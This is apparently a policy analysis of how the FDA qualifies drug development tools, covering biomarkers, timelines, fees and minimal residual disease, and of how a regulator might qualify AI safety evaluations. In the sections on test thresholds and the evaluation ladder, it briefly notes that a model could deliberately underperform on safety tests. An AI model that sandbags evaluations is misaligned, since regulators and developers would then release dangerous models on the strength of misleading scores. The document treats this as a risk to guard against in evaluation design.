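The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials all spent 24 hours in the hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who can go home. The decision would be based only on the model's output, and a participant wrongly sent home might not get treatment in time. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high.

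Drug B is an injectable medicine sold in vials, and an AI system checks images of every vial for the wrong fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. This lowers the AI system's influence, so the model risk is medium.

The higher the risk, the more the company has to show. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may want a full account of the design and training data, plus results on data the developers did not use to build it. If the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model. It can also test the model more rigorously, add safety controls, build the model differently, or revise or abandon the proposed use.

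The roles change with an AI evaluation, which is the instrument the regulator uses to judge the AI model. In the hypothetical biology evaluation, a score of 63 or lower is enough by itself to permit release without stronger safeguards. Under the FDA's method, the score's influence and the consequence of an error would both be high.

According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the guidance draws on more than 500 drug submissions with AI components that the agency received between 2016 and 2023. The guidance is apparently still a draft, since the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances issued in 2026 up to October 20. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of commissioner Marty Makary and the agency's chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI policy uncertain.

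### Four tiers instead of one decision

Instead of one decision on a complete package, Friends of Cancer Research proposes four levels of recognition:

| Tier | What the requestor shows | What the tier permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The instrument measures accurately and gives repeatable results | Collecting data in trials |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early clinical evidence and a plausible biological explanation support the biomarker | Exploratory analyses and new hypotheses |
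| 3. Development qualification | Clinical evidence links the biomarker to the outcome | Lower-risk uses, such as selecting patients, in any company's trials; higher-risk uses only within a particular drug program |
| 4. Full qualification | Clinical evidence is strong and consistent enough for wider use | Higher-risk uses, such as surrogate endpoints, in any company's trials |

Requestors could enter at whichever tier their evidence supported. If the FDA had already relied on a biomarker in one company's drug program, that experience would count toward tier 3. Kidney volume and fibrinogen, as tools for selecting patients, would also seem to fit tier 3.

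The Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reported the working group's arguments from a June 2026 briefing. Rasika Kalamegham of the drug company Genentech said the current process calls for all the data at once, although evidence accumulates in stages and different organizations produce different parts of it. With tiers, a company that makes a measuring device could show that the device works and leave clinicians to show that the measurement matters.

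Congress would have to rewrite section 507 to create the tiers, as Friends of Cancer Research acknowledges. A new program for AI evaluations could include them from the start.

Tiers could also make weak tools look officially approved. For example, a regulator might have given tier 3 recognition to the extra heartbeats studied in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial as a way to select high-risk patients, because they predicted sudden death. A company could then have cited that recognition when promoting a drug that suppressed the beats, even though tier 3 would not have covered that use. Similarly, an AI developer might advertise that its model had passed a "government-recognized" safety test when the regulator had confirmed only that the test's scoring was repeatable.

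Michael Montalto of the drug company Amgen compared the tiers to accelerated approval, according to the Pink Sheet. The FDA has required companies that use accelerated approval to run further trials, but a tool could stay in a lower tier. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting lower-tier recognition expire unless the requestor added evidence. The regulator should also take into account the working group's interests, since 10 of the group's 19 members work for drug companies, which would benefit from earlier recognition.

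### Calculating whether a test is good enough

A simple calculation shows how the cost of errors affects whether a test is good enough. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 5 percent of new AI models are dangerous, meaning that they would cause serious harm without stronger safeguards. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and clears 90 percent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

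| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

A model that fails has a 32 percent (45/140) chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.6 percent (5/860) for a model that passes.

Whether 0.6 percent is low enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. A miss is a dangerous model released without the safeguards. A false alarm is a safe model restricted for no reason. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, and suppose a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pR*, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Restriction is therefore cheaper when:

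*p* > 1 / (*R* + 1)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. With this test, that means restricting models that fail and releasing models that pass. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Even a model that passes is then too risky to release, so the regulator should restrict every model whatever its score, and the test is useless for the decision.

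The next table gives the total cost of different policies for the 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1:

| Policy | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Restrict every model | 950 | 950 |
| Release models that pass | 195 | 5,095 |
| Release models that pass with a stricter threshold | 390 | 880 |
| Release models that pass two independent tests | 191 | 681 |

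In the right-hand column, using the original test costs more than five times as much as restricting everything. The stricter threshold catches 99 percent of dangerous models but clears only 60 percent of safe ones. It makes the test slightly better than restricting everything when a miss costs 1,000, but doubles the test's cost when a miss costs 20. The FDA also advises requestors to consider the costs of different errors when choosing a biomarker's cutoff.

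Adding a second test of the same accuracy lowers the figures in both columns, because each test then has less influence on the decision. But the figures assume that the two tests make mistakes independently. If a model can deliberately underperform on both, the second test may add little.

The FDA's two-factor assessment would probably rate the consequences in both columns as "high", so it could not distinguish them. The calculation can, but only if the regulator supplies numbers that nobody knows. The columns differ only in how much harm a miss would do, by a factor of 50, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

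The share of dangerous models may also change. If it rose from 5 to 40 percent as models became more capable, a model that passed would have about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. That is above the 4.8 percent threshold, so the test would no longer be good enough even for the first decision, although its accuracy had not changed. A regulator that qualified such a test would need to re-examine the qualification as models became more capable.

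### A ladder for AI evaluations

An AI evaluation could start with a use that needs little evidence and move to more consequential uses as evidence accumulates. The biology test might do this in four stages.

**Research signal.** Researchers use the scores to compare models and decide what to study next. A misleading score mostly wastes their time. The test's developer should show that repeated runs give similar scores, that the scoring is correct and that the questions cover the main kinds of troubleshooting. Friends of Cancer Research would require roughly the same evidence for tiers 1 and 2.

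**Trigger for closer testing.** The developer of a model that scores high must pay for a more thorough check, such as a laboratory uplift trial. A false alarm wastes only money and time, so the regulator can set the threshold low enough to send many safe models for checking. A miss can be as serious as a wrongful release if nobody looks again at models with low scores. The added evidence should therefore show that the test rarely misses models that the closer check finds dangerous, when evaluators make a serious effort to draw out the models' abilities. The regulator could also send a random sample of low-scoring models for the closer check, much as Drug B's manufacturer measures a sample of vials. This would reveal some of the misses and provide evidence for the higher rungs.

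**Ground for requiring safeguards.** A developer that has to add expensive safeguards because of a high score can fairly ask whether its model is dangerous. In the invented example, about two-thirds of the models that fail are safe. That is acceptable if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only twice as bad, restriction makes sense only when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 33 percent, and for a model that fails, the chance is just below that. To require safeguards, the regulator needs evidence that high scores predict what people can do with a model's help, and a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Different laboratories should also reach the same result for the same model.

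An evaluation can serve as a ground for release, as in the illustrative biology statement, where a low score permits release without the stronger safeguards. The regulator then needs evidence that a low score reflects a lack of ability, rather than poor elicitation or a model that deliberately underperformed. It also needs evidence that the evaluation misses capable models rarely enough, given the harm at stake.

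That last requirement could be impossible to meet for the worst harms. If a test catches all 29 dangerous models it is tried on, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of such models. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the test still clears 90 percent of safe models, it has to catch about 98.3 percent of the dangerous ones. Showing that with the same confidence would take 174 dangerous models without a miss. Evaluators could train many variants of a few models, but the variants would probably share weaknesses and so provide less evidence than 174 unrelated models. For such harms, the regulator should also require independent evidence before release, such as an uplift trial.

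## How long has qualification taken, and why?

By July 31, 2026, the FDA had qualified 22 drug development tools: 11 biomarkers, 10 clinical outcome assessments and one animal model. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026) reports these figures from the agency's twice-yearly count, which also showed 160 projects in development. Nobody has published a full set of dates, but clinical outcome assessments have taken about six years on average to qualify. Of the three newest biomarkers, one took more than five years and another more than seven.

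### Biomarkers

*Hurry Up and Wait* used the FDA's public database to follow every biomarker project the agency had accepted by July 1, 2025. Of the 61 projects, 30 were still at the letter-of-intent stage and 18 had reached the qualification plan. The FDA had qualified eight, all of which it had reviewed under the process that predated the 21st Century Cures Act. (The agency's own five-year report counts two of them, a kidney safety panel and a marker for malaria studies, as qualified under the new law, presumably because it finished them after the law took effect.)

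The FDA qualified no biomarkers between 2018 and November 2025, then three in two months. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* lists them:

- **Glutamate dehydrogenase**, a blood marker of liver injury caused by drugs. It is meant for trial participants whose usual liver tests are hard to interpret because damaged muscle also raises the results.
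- **AIM-NASH**, software from the company PathAI that scores liver biopsies from patients with a severe form of fatty liver disease.
- **Bone mineral density**, the surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials.

PathAI's project took more than five years. The bone density team sent its letter in 2018 and got its answer in December 2025, almost a year later than expected. These three appear to be the first biomarkers to go through the new process from start to finish, nine years after Congress created it, and the July 2026 count included no others.

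### Outcome assessments and device tools

Yang and colleagues found 86 clinical outcome assessments on the FDA's lists in October 2024. The agency had qualified seven and refused one after a full review. One of the seven has an unclear start date. The other six took between 4.3 years (the KCCQ, a heart failure questionnaire) and 8.4 years (a pair of asthma diaries), and the lung cancer questionnaire took 6.7 years. All seven entered the program before the Cures Act passed in December 2016, so almost eight years later, the FDA had not qualified any outcome assessment that entered under the new law.

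The count has risen since then. FDA (2026) listed eight at the start of the year, and there were ten by the end of July. In August, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path, 2026) announced that a ten-question measure of fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis had been qualified. The July count may already include it. C-Path's consortium had evidence that the score detects improvement over time, and such evidence was missing for the lung cancer questionnaire. The announcement gives no starting date, so it does not show whether a project begun after 2016 has succeeded.

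The device center has been more productive. The FDA lists 21 qualified device tools, the first from October 2017 and the latest from February 2026, with between one and four in each full year. By the end of 2025 the center had qualified 19, while the drug program had qualified at most 11 biomarkers and outcome assessments over the same period. The device list doesn't include submission dates, so it can't show how long each qualification took.

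The KCCQ went through both programs, which allows a rough comparison. The device center qualified the questionnaire in October 2017, about three years after first inviting nominations for its pilot, so the review can't have taken much longer than three years. The drug program received it in December 2015 and qualified it in April 2020, more than four years later.

### The FDA's time and the requestor's time

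The studies of biomarkers and outcome assessments measured different steps of the process. The number of projects or submissions behind each figure is in parentheses:

| Step | Who is working | Biomarkers, median | Outcome assessments, mean | FDA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter | FDA | 6 months (43) | 3.6 months (38) | 3 months |
| Preparation of the plan | Requestor | 32 months (16) | Not measured | None |
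| Review of the plan | FDA | 14 months (13) | 8.4 months (10) | 6 months |
| Preparation of the full package | Requestor | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| Review of the full package | FDA | Not measured | 12.5 months (5) | 10 months |

For biomarkers, the median times for the three measured steps add up to 52 months, of which the FDA accounts for 20, or 38 percent. The total is only a rough guide because the medians come from different groups of projects. If the FDA had met its targets, the total would have been 41 months.

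The six outcome assessments with known dates took an average of 6.2 years, or about 74 months, to qualify. The average review times add up to 24.5 months, and Yang and colleagues found that the completeness checks before the reviews took another 3.5. By this estimate, the FDA accounted for 28 of the 74 months, again about 38 percent. Meeting every target would have saved five or six months. This estimate is even rougher, because the six tools began under the older process while most of the review times come from newer submissions.

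In both cases the requestor seems to have used more of the time than the agency. The split is imprecise, though, because several features of the data make the requestor's share look larger or smaller than it was.

When the FDA rejected a submission and the requestor tried again, *Hurry Up and Wait* used only the dates from the last attempt. Suppose the FDA spends eight months on a plan before rejecting it, and the requestor sends a better one six months later. The study would count all 14 months as preparation, although the FDA spent eight of them reviewing the first plan. This makes the agency look faster than it was.

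Other choices make the FDA look slower. Its targets exclude the time spent checking that a submission is complete. The agency's guidance describes the posted start date as the date full review began, but Yang and colleagues treated the date in the database as the submission date and took the start of review from the FDA's letters to requestors. If they are right, the biomarker review times include the completeness check. For outcome assessments, the check averaged 27 days for letters of intent and 76 days for qualification plans, so it would explain some of the overrun on biomarkers but probably not most of it. In the FDA's program for novel tools, the clock also pauses whenever reviewers ask the requestor for more information.

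The 32-month figure for preparation is almost certainly too low, because it covers only the 16 projects that had submitted a plan and had usable dates. Another 30 had submitted no plan. Some of those had only just joined, but others may have stalled permanently without withdrawing.

### How far to trust the figures

Several important numbers rest on only five full packages, four surrogate endpoints or six complete timelines. Yang and colleagues could find no review dates for 22 outcome assessments submitted before the Cures Act. Of the 60 submissions they could check, the FDA reviewed 28 late. The averages also hide wide variation, with reviews of outcome assessment plans taking from 2 to 23 months. There are small errors as well. *Hurry Up and Wait* puts the overrun on biomarker plans at seven months, but the difference between the 14 months taken and the 6-month target is eight.

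The people who produced the figures also want the program to change. Five employees of Friends of Cancer Research, which is campaigning for new legislation, wrote *Hurry Up and Wait*. Yang's team works mainly at Genentech, a drug company that would benefit from faster decisions. Both teams took their data from public FDA records, so anyone can check the counts. Their interests matter more when judging the remedies they propose, such as a separate program for surrogate endpoints.

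### Is the science simply hard?

Some of the time qualification takes is due to the difficulty of the evidence. Requestors took a median of 47 months to prepare a plan for a surrogate endpoint, 16 months longer than for other biomarkers. This is consistent with difficulty driving the schedule, since surrogates need the most evidence. By contrast, half of the eight biomarkers qualified by July 2025 were safety markers, which usually supplement existing safety tests.

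The difficulty of the science can't easily explain why the FDA is slow to review letters of intent, which contain a proposal and little new data. The FDA took a median of 5.1 months to decide on biomarker letters submitted before its November 2020 guidance. It took a median of 13.4 months for the 12 submitted afterward, even though the guidance had set a target of three months.

Few projects reach the full package stage, so the FDA cannot be turning down many finished ones. FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process under Section 507* records 118 letters of intent in the five years after the Act passed, of which the FDA accepted 63. The FDA received 51 qualification plans but only seven full packages. The report lists six tools as qualified, but it omits the KCCQ, so the true figure is at least seven. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program,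 and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) gives yearly figures for outcome assessments, which total 80 letters, 57 plans and 11 full packages from 2019 to 2025. Even if the FDA had approved every package immediately, it would have qualified no more than 11 tools in those seven years.

### Fees and deadlines

Drug companies pay the FDA fees under a law that Congress renews every five years, and in return the agency commits to deadlines for reviewing their products. Biomarker qualification has no fee income. Campbell (2026) notes in *Regulatory Perspectives* that the Cures Act requires only that the FDA set "reasonable timeframes" for each kind of submission, and nothing happens if the agency misses them.

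Reviewers with both kinds of work therefore have good reason to put qualification second. In a December 2025 meeting, FDA officials said that projects are delayed when staff shortages make specialists from the agency's divisions unavailable. Yet according to SDD Wiki's *Session XI Federal Perspectives*, a set of unofficial conference notes, the drug center was meeting all its user-fee deadlines in April 2026. If the notes are accurate, the shortage did not affect all work equally.

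Michael Montalto, who helped take AIM-NASH through the process at PathAI before he moved to Amgen, attributed long gaps between stages to a lack of dedicated staff and money. He also said PathAI had trouble finding out what validation the agency would accept. That uncertainty makes the division of time above harder to interpret, because a requestor who has to guess at the standard will spend longer preparing, and that delay will be counted as the requestor's time.

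Money and deadlines can't fully explain how long qualification takes, though. The outcome assessment track charges no submission fee and has the same nonbinding targets, but its letters took an average of 3.6 months. The device center charges no fee either. Without protected funding, a program's speed probably depends heavily on how its managers run it and on its reviewers' other work.

### Who pays for a tool that everyone can use?

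A company that develops a qualified tool bears the cost and then shares the benefit with its competitors. As a result, according to former FDA official Janet Woodcock, nobody is in charge of developing biomarkers. The FDA says that qualifying a tool often takes more resources than a single organization has, and it encourages companies, nonprofits and universities to form partnerships.

The list of requestors fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues found that private companies acting alone had submitted only 15 percent of outcome assessments, compared with 43 percent from public-private partnerships and 42 percent from academics. The Critical Path Institute was responsible for 19 of the 86 projects and four of the seven successes, and its consortium has since brought the institute's total successes to six. According to the institute's August 2026 announcement, the federal government provides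 56 percent of its funding, about $24 million. So although the FDA's program has no dedicated fees, public money has funded much of its most successful requestor's budget.

AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* describes other reasons for companies not to seek qualification. Small technology firms and universities often want to keep their methods secret, but the law requires publication. John Stone, who helped write the Cures Act as a congressional staff member, recalled that early drafts included a second, confidential route with limits on review times. The FDA opposed that route because of the resources it would need, and industry lost some of its enthusiasm when Congress dropped it.

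According to Montalto, drug companies may also hesitate to try a new biomarker in their own trials because an unfavorable result could count against the drug. Such hesitation deprives requestors of data they need. And a toolmaker that finishes the process after five years has no guarantee that anyone will still want the tool.

These incentives help explain why so few projects reach the last stage, but not why the FDA takes a year to answer a letter.

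### The staff losses of 2025

The FDA reportedly lost 20 percent of its full-time staff in the 2025 layoffs, according to DLA Piper's *2025 FDA in focus and 2026 outlook*. Woodcock expects that, as a result, outside organizations will have to lead biomarker development for the next few years.

The layoffs can't have caused the earlier record, because the long gap in biomarker qualifications began in 2018 and Yang's data end in October 2024. The FDA qualified three biomarkers at the end of 2025, after the layoffs, but those projects were already near completion. If the layoffs have slowed the review of new letters and plans, the effect on qualifications might not be visible for several years.

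Of these causes, the requestors' long preparation probably accounts for most of the elapsed time, both because the evidence is difficult to produce and because the incentives are weak. Slow reviews have added roughly six months to a year beyond the FDA's targets. Nobody knows how much of the preparation time comes from unclear standards, the part a regulator could most easily fix.

### The FDA's answer

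FDA officials acknowledge that staff shortages cause delays but say the process is getting faster. Reasner and colleagues, who run FDA programs for drug development tools and patient-focused research, report that the average time to decide on a letter for ISTAND, the program for novel tools, fell by more than half in 2025. They credit greater experience with such tools. Moser (2026), in *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue*, reported similar progress and strain in the biomarker program.

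ISTAND has improved, but the improvement is still at an early stage. When the FDA made the program permanent in July 2025, the program had accepted eight submissions in almost five years. A year later it had 27 projects in development, 24 of them at the letter stage, but it had still not qualified a tool.

Lowell Zeta, an FDA deputy commissioner, offered a different defense at a February 2026 meeting, saying that large companies often choose to develop biomarkers within their own drug programs and that requestors don't always understand the FDA's standards for data quality. If so, the count is low partly because companies have another route, which the next section compares with qualification. But the agency is at least partly responsible for any misunderstanding of its standards, since it sets them and hasn't finished its guidance on biomarker evidence.

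### What changed in 2026

Under the new outline for biomarker letters, published in February, requestors have to provide a timeline of the whole project, estimating how long each step will take and identifying anything outside their control, such as another group's study or a test still in development. This could help the FDA spot unrealistic projects before accepting them, but the outline places no new obligation on the agency's reviewers.

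In May, the FDA announced a "biomarker incubator", through which its drug center will collect and analyze data from many sources. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* explains that the pilot concerns kidney injury caused by drugs. The FDA is adding data from past submissions to the Critical Path Institute's existing repository. It has also asked companies and academics for results on six urine markers if neither the agency nor the repository has them yet, and wants to know what stops them from sharing.

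The incubator addresses one of the most stubborn causes of delay, the difficulty of getting data. The bone density team spent much of its time finding old trial data and negotiating access to it, while the FDA already holds data that no outside requestor could assemble. But companies contribute voluntarily, and the FDA intends the incubator to complement qualification. The agency may use the results to evaluate biomarkers that nobody has submitted to the qualification program.

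The largest change may come from user fees. In January 2026, the FDA and industry agreed on draft language about drug development tools for the next five-year fee program. The meeting minutes don't show how much money qualification would get or whether deadlines would come with it. The current program runs until September 2027, so new money is unlikely to arrive before then.

People have expected this kind of improvement before, which is some reason for caution. Citeline's *Biomarker Qualification 2.0*, written while an earlier renewal of the fee program was pending, reported that new user-fee resources and the Cures Act would improve the pathway. Citeline's *What's The Plan?*, from the same period, reported that the FDA expected the new qualification-plan stage to speed up tool development. The biomarkers that went through that stage did not emerge until late 2025.

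### What a new program could expect

Qualifying an AI evaluation would probably take less than six years. The FDA's requestors had to recruit patients, wait for diseases to progress and obtain records from companies that had little reason to share them. The developer of an AI evaluation can run it on several models within days and repeat it when a reviewer asks for another analysis. For a modest use, such as choosing which models need closer testing, preparation could take much less than 32 months.

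Qualification would not be quick for every use. A requestor who wanted to show that a test predicts what novices can do in a laboratory would need many trials like Active Site's, and a more efficient regulator could not shorten the time cells take to grow. The bone density project is a reasonable warning for that kind of claim.

The FDA's experience also suggests that opening a qualification program isn't enough, because somebody has to pay for the studies. An AI company has little reason to fund a test that its rivals can use and that might count against its own models. A government could support an organization like the Critical Path Institute, or charge developers a fee and spend part of it on validation. It could also require companies to share the results of tests they have already run.

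Reviewers need protected time and deadlines that cover everything from submission to decision, including the completeness check and any pauses. Otherwise a regulator can report that it is on schedule while requestors wait. The deadlines would also have to be shorter than the FDA's, because a regulator that met every FDA target would still spend 19 months on its reviews.

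## Is formal qualification better than case-by-case acceptance?

Companies can ask the FDA to accept a new measure for one drug, seek early advice, or rely on a record of earlier use, without waiting for the agency to qualify the measure. The value of qualification depends on what it adds to these routes.

### The other routes

According to Friends of Cancer Research, product-specific acceptance can follow a drug's schedule and keeps the company's data confidential. If the drug succeeds, the FDA's public documents describe the measure and how the company used it, but if the drug fails, the evidence about the measure may never become public, even if the measure worked well. People may also blame the measure for a failure caused by a badly designed trial.

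Companies and researchers can also discuss a measure with FDA staff in informal meetings or ask for a letter of support. In such a letter, the agency encourages further study of a promising tool. Neither means that the FDA has accepted the measure, and its advice may change as evidence accumulates.

The last route is precedent. As a measure appears in more trials, the FDA and outside scientists may come to trust it. This route requires no application, but no one can be sure when the evidence will be enough.

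| Route | Speed | Secrecy of data | Who pays | Can others reuse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Often five years or more | The FDA publishes submissions | The requestor, often a consortium | Yes, within the context of use |
| Product-specific acceptance | Follows the drug's schedule | Data stay confidential | The company | Only as an example; the next company makes its own case |
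| Early advice and letters of support | Quick, but without formal acceptance | Varies | Whoever is developing the tool | There is no ruling to reuse |
| Precedent | Unpredictable | Companies have to share trial data | Many companies and researchers | Largely, though each company still justifies its own use |

Companies have long complained about the regulatory burden of qualification. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015) reported a survey of 24 drug and biotechnology companies, which rated regulatory complexity as a bigger obstacle than scientific or technical complexity for several kinds of biomarker, including markers of sudden liver and kidney damage in patients. Two industry trade groups commissioned the survey, so it shows companies' views of the process rather than how demanding it needed to be.

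### Minimal residual disease: acceptance by precedent

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of white blood cell. Drug companies used to win accelerated approval by showing that a drug shrank the cancer in enough patients. Treatments now do this for more than 90 percent of newly diagnosed patients, so a trial might have to be impossibly large to show that a new drug does better. Measuring survival takes a long time because these patients typically live for 7 to 10 years.

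Minimal residual disease (MRD) is the cancer that remains after treatment. Laboratories look for it in bone marrow with tests that can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal cells. Patients with no detectable MRD tend to do better, but that alone doesn't make MRD a good surrogate endpoint.

Two outside groups, one at the University of Miami and one international, pooled data from past trials to study the link between MRD and later outcomes. The FDA did the same with data that companies had submitted to it. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), outside advisers considered all three analyses on April 12, 2024, and voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using MRD for accelerated approval.

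The advisers still had reservations. A few thought the evidence was weaker for patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment, and some worried that trials relying on MRD would miss side effects. Oncology Nursing News' *FDA’s ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval* quotes one adviser as saying that MRD "does fall short of true surrogacy" but meets the lower standard for accelerated approval.

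The FDA turned the vote into general advice in its draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). It prefers randomized trials that continue after the MRD result, so that the same trial can show whether the drug delays the disease or extends life. The advice is not binding, and each company still has to justify using MRD in its patients and show that its laboratory test is sound. The FDA considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment, and doesn't know whether the pooled results apply to CAR T-cell therapies, which use modified immune cells. Craven (2026) reported in *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* that commenters wanted more examples and an extension to other blood cancers.

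Iberdomide, a drug from Bristol Myers Squibb, was an early test of the approach. *BMS bags first FDA approval for CELMoD franchise* (Liu, 2026) reports that the FDA approved it on August 14. The approval was for a combination treatment for adults who had already had at least one other treatment (*FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM*, The Cancer Letter, 2026). *Iberdomide Plus Daratumumab/Dexamethasone Improves MRD-Negative CR vs DVd in Relapsed/Refractory Myeloma* (OncLive, 2026) reports that 41.1 percent of patients on the new combination had a complete response with no detectable MRD, compared with 20.7 percent on an existing combination.

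The company announced longer-term results on October 8. *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%, Trial Finds* (McCormick, 2026) reported that the median time until the disease worsened or the patient died was 42 months on the new combination and 20 months on the old one. The surrogate had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the group of patients for whom some advisers had found the evidence weaker. However, one drug can't validate a surrogate, and delaying the disease doesn't necessarily extend life. If the company had waited for this result before applying, approval would probably have come at least eight months later, given a normal review of 6 to 10 months.

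For MRD, precedent was not obviously faster than qualification. Myeloma researchers standardized the definition of an MRD-negative response in 2016, ten years before the draft guidance, while the bone density project took 12 years to qualify its surrogate. But the FDA did pool evidence from many trials, debate it in public and publish advice that any company could use. The MRD case therefore shows that a regulator can achieve much of what qualification is meant to achieve without a qualification program.

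### How much have companies used qualified tools?

Yang and colleagues searched FDA approval documents for the seven clinical outcome assessments that the agency had qualified by October 2024. Three of them had supported reviews of 11 medicines, but only as secondary or exploratory endpoints, not as the primary endpoint, which is the main measure of whether a trial succeeds.

Even the figure of 11 overstates the effect of qualification. For eight of the medicines, companies used the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ), a heart failure tool. According to Yang and colleagues, four of those uses came before the FDA qualified it. That leaves seven medicines for which companies used a tool that was already qualified, and some of those companies might have used it even without qualification.

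The KCCQ's developers published it in 2000, and it appeared in an FDA drug review as early as 2003. Companies had used it as a secondary endpoint for several drugs by April 2020, but the drug center qualified it that month only as a "measure" that needed further development. Afterward, companies used it as a secondary endpoint for two more drugs and as an exploratory endpoint for another two. It is the only one of the seven tools to appear on drug labels, with three so far. By October 2024, the FDA had not updated the tool's qualification to reflect this experience. The agency's guidance lets the original requestor propose changes, but doesn't explain how a "measure" can become an accepted primary or secondary endpoint.

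The device center had already issued a more useful ruling on the same questionnaire, allowing manufacturers to use it as a primary or secondary endpoint. The drug center's ruling was therefore weaker because of how that center chose to word its decisions, not because of qualification itself.

The FDA qualified EXACT, a questionnaire about flare-ups of the lung disease COPD, in January 2014, and trials of three COPD drugs later used it. But the labels of all three drugs cite an unqualified alternative, the St. George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which was a secondary endpoint in their trials.

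For one of those drugs, the company asked to use a qualified questionnaire as a secondary endpoint. (Yang and colleagues call it EXACT in two places and E-RS, a related qualified tool, in another.) The FDA recommended exploratory use instead, because it considered patients' reports of symptoms generally unreliable in studies of moderate to severe disease. That reason is hard to reconcile with the label, because the St. George's questionnaire also relies on patients' reports.

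Some of the low uptake has more favorable explanations. The FDA qualified all seven tools for exploratory use, so it is not surprising that none became a primary endpoint. It qualified the four unused tools between November 2017 and December 2020, so a company that then designed a trial around one might not have had an approved drug by October 2024. The search also missed any use in trials of drugs that failed or were still in development. It covered only outcome assessments, so it doesn't show how often companies use qualified biomarkers.

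These explanations don't account for the KCCQ or EXACT, which companies did use. Qualification saves work only if reviewers follow it, and in both cases it had little visible effect on what they would accept. According to Friends of Cancer Research, companies are similarly unsure whether reviewers will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence.

### What would be lost without it?

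The case for qualification is strongest where the other routes keep evidence private. When a company develops a questionnaire for its own drug, the supporting data are tied to a protected application. A rival can read that the FDA accepted the questionnaire but may not be able to see why or rely on the same data. When the FDA qualified fibrinogen, by contrast, anyone could read the agency's analysis and see how small the saving was likely to be.

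Qualification also lets companies work to one standard. Under product-specific acceptance, two companies may get different answers about similar measures, and neither can easily tell whether the difference is justified. A public context of use gives both the same starting point, if reviewers respect it.

Finally, qualification can support shared tools that no single company would fund, such as the bone density surrogate. But the MRD groups also pooled data from many trials, and they did so outside the qualification program. Both projects needed access to data and a way to turn the result into a public decision.

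### Reusing evidence from individual reviews

*Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, published by the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy in July 2026, makes 42 preliminary recommendations for getting more out of product-specific reviews. It treats this as a separate task from reforming qualification, though it describes the two as overlapping.

Several recommendations would make precedents easier to use. One is that the FDA publish more case studies of how it judged biomarkers in individual applications, including cases in which a later trial failed to confirm the benefit that a surrogate had predicted. Another is that it explain how much an earlier acceptance counts when a company proposes the same biomarker, such as MRD, for a different disease, group of patients or laboratory test.

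Other recommendations are for companies to write consent forms and data agreements that let researchers reuse samples after a trial ends, and for partnerships between government and industry to standardize data collection across trials. These partnerships would also look for ways to share the cost that now falls on the first company to develop a biomarker.

The case studies are the most practical of these ideas, since the FDA already has the reviews and could start with those it has made public. Sharing data would be harder. Companies told the institute that ownership, privacy, patients' consent and competition are all obstacles, and the recommendations don't yet include a source of funding. People on the regulatory side warned that different decisions about the same biomarker may reflect real differences between diseases or drugs. The FDA would therefore have to explain in each case study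 which facts mattered, or companies could draw the wrong lesson.

### AI developers as their own reviewers

AI developers mostly choose and run their own evaluations and publish the results in a report on each new model. This resembles product-specific acceptance, because each developer makes a separate case for each product. But a drug company has to persuade an FDA reviewer that its evidence is good enough, while an AI developer usually decides that for itself. Some developers share details with government AI institutes, but that is not the same as needing a regulator's agreement.

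*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used 23 criteria to check how reports on three models released in spring 2025 described their chemical and biological benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the criteria, but none met the other seven. For example, no report fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

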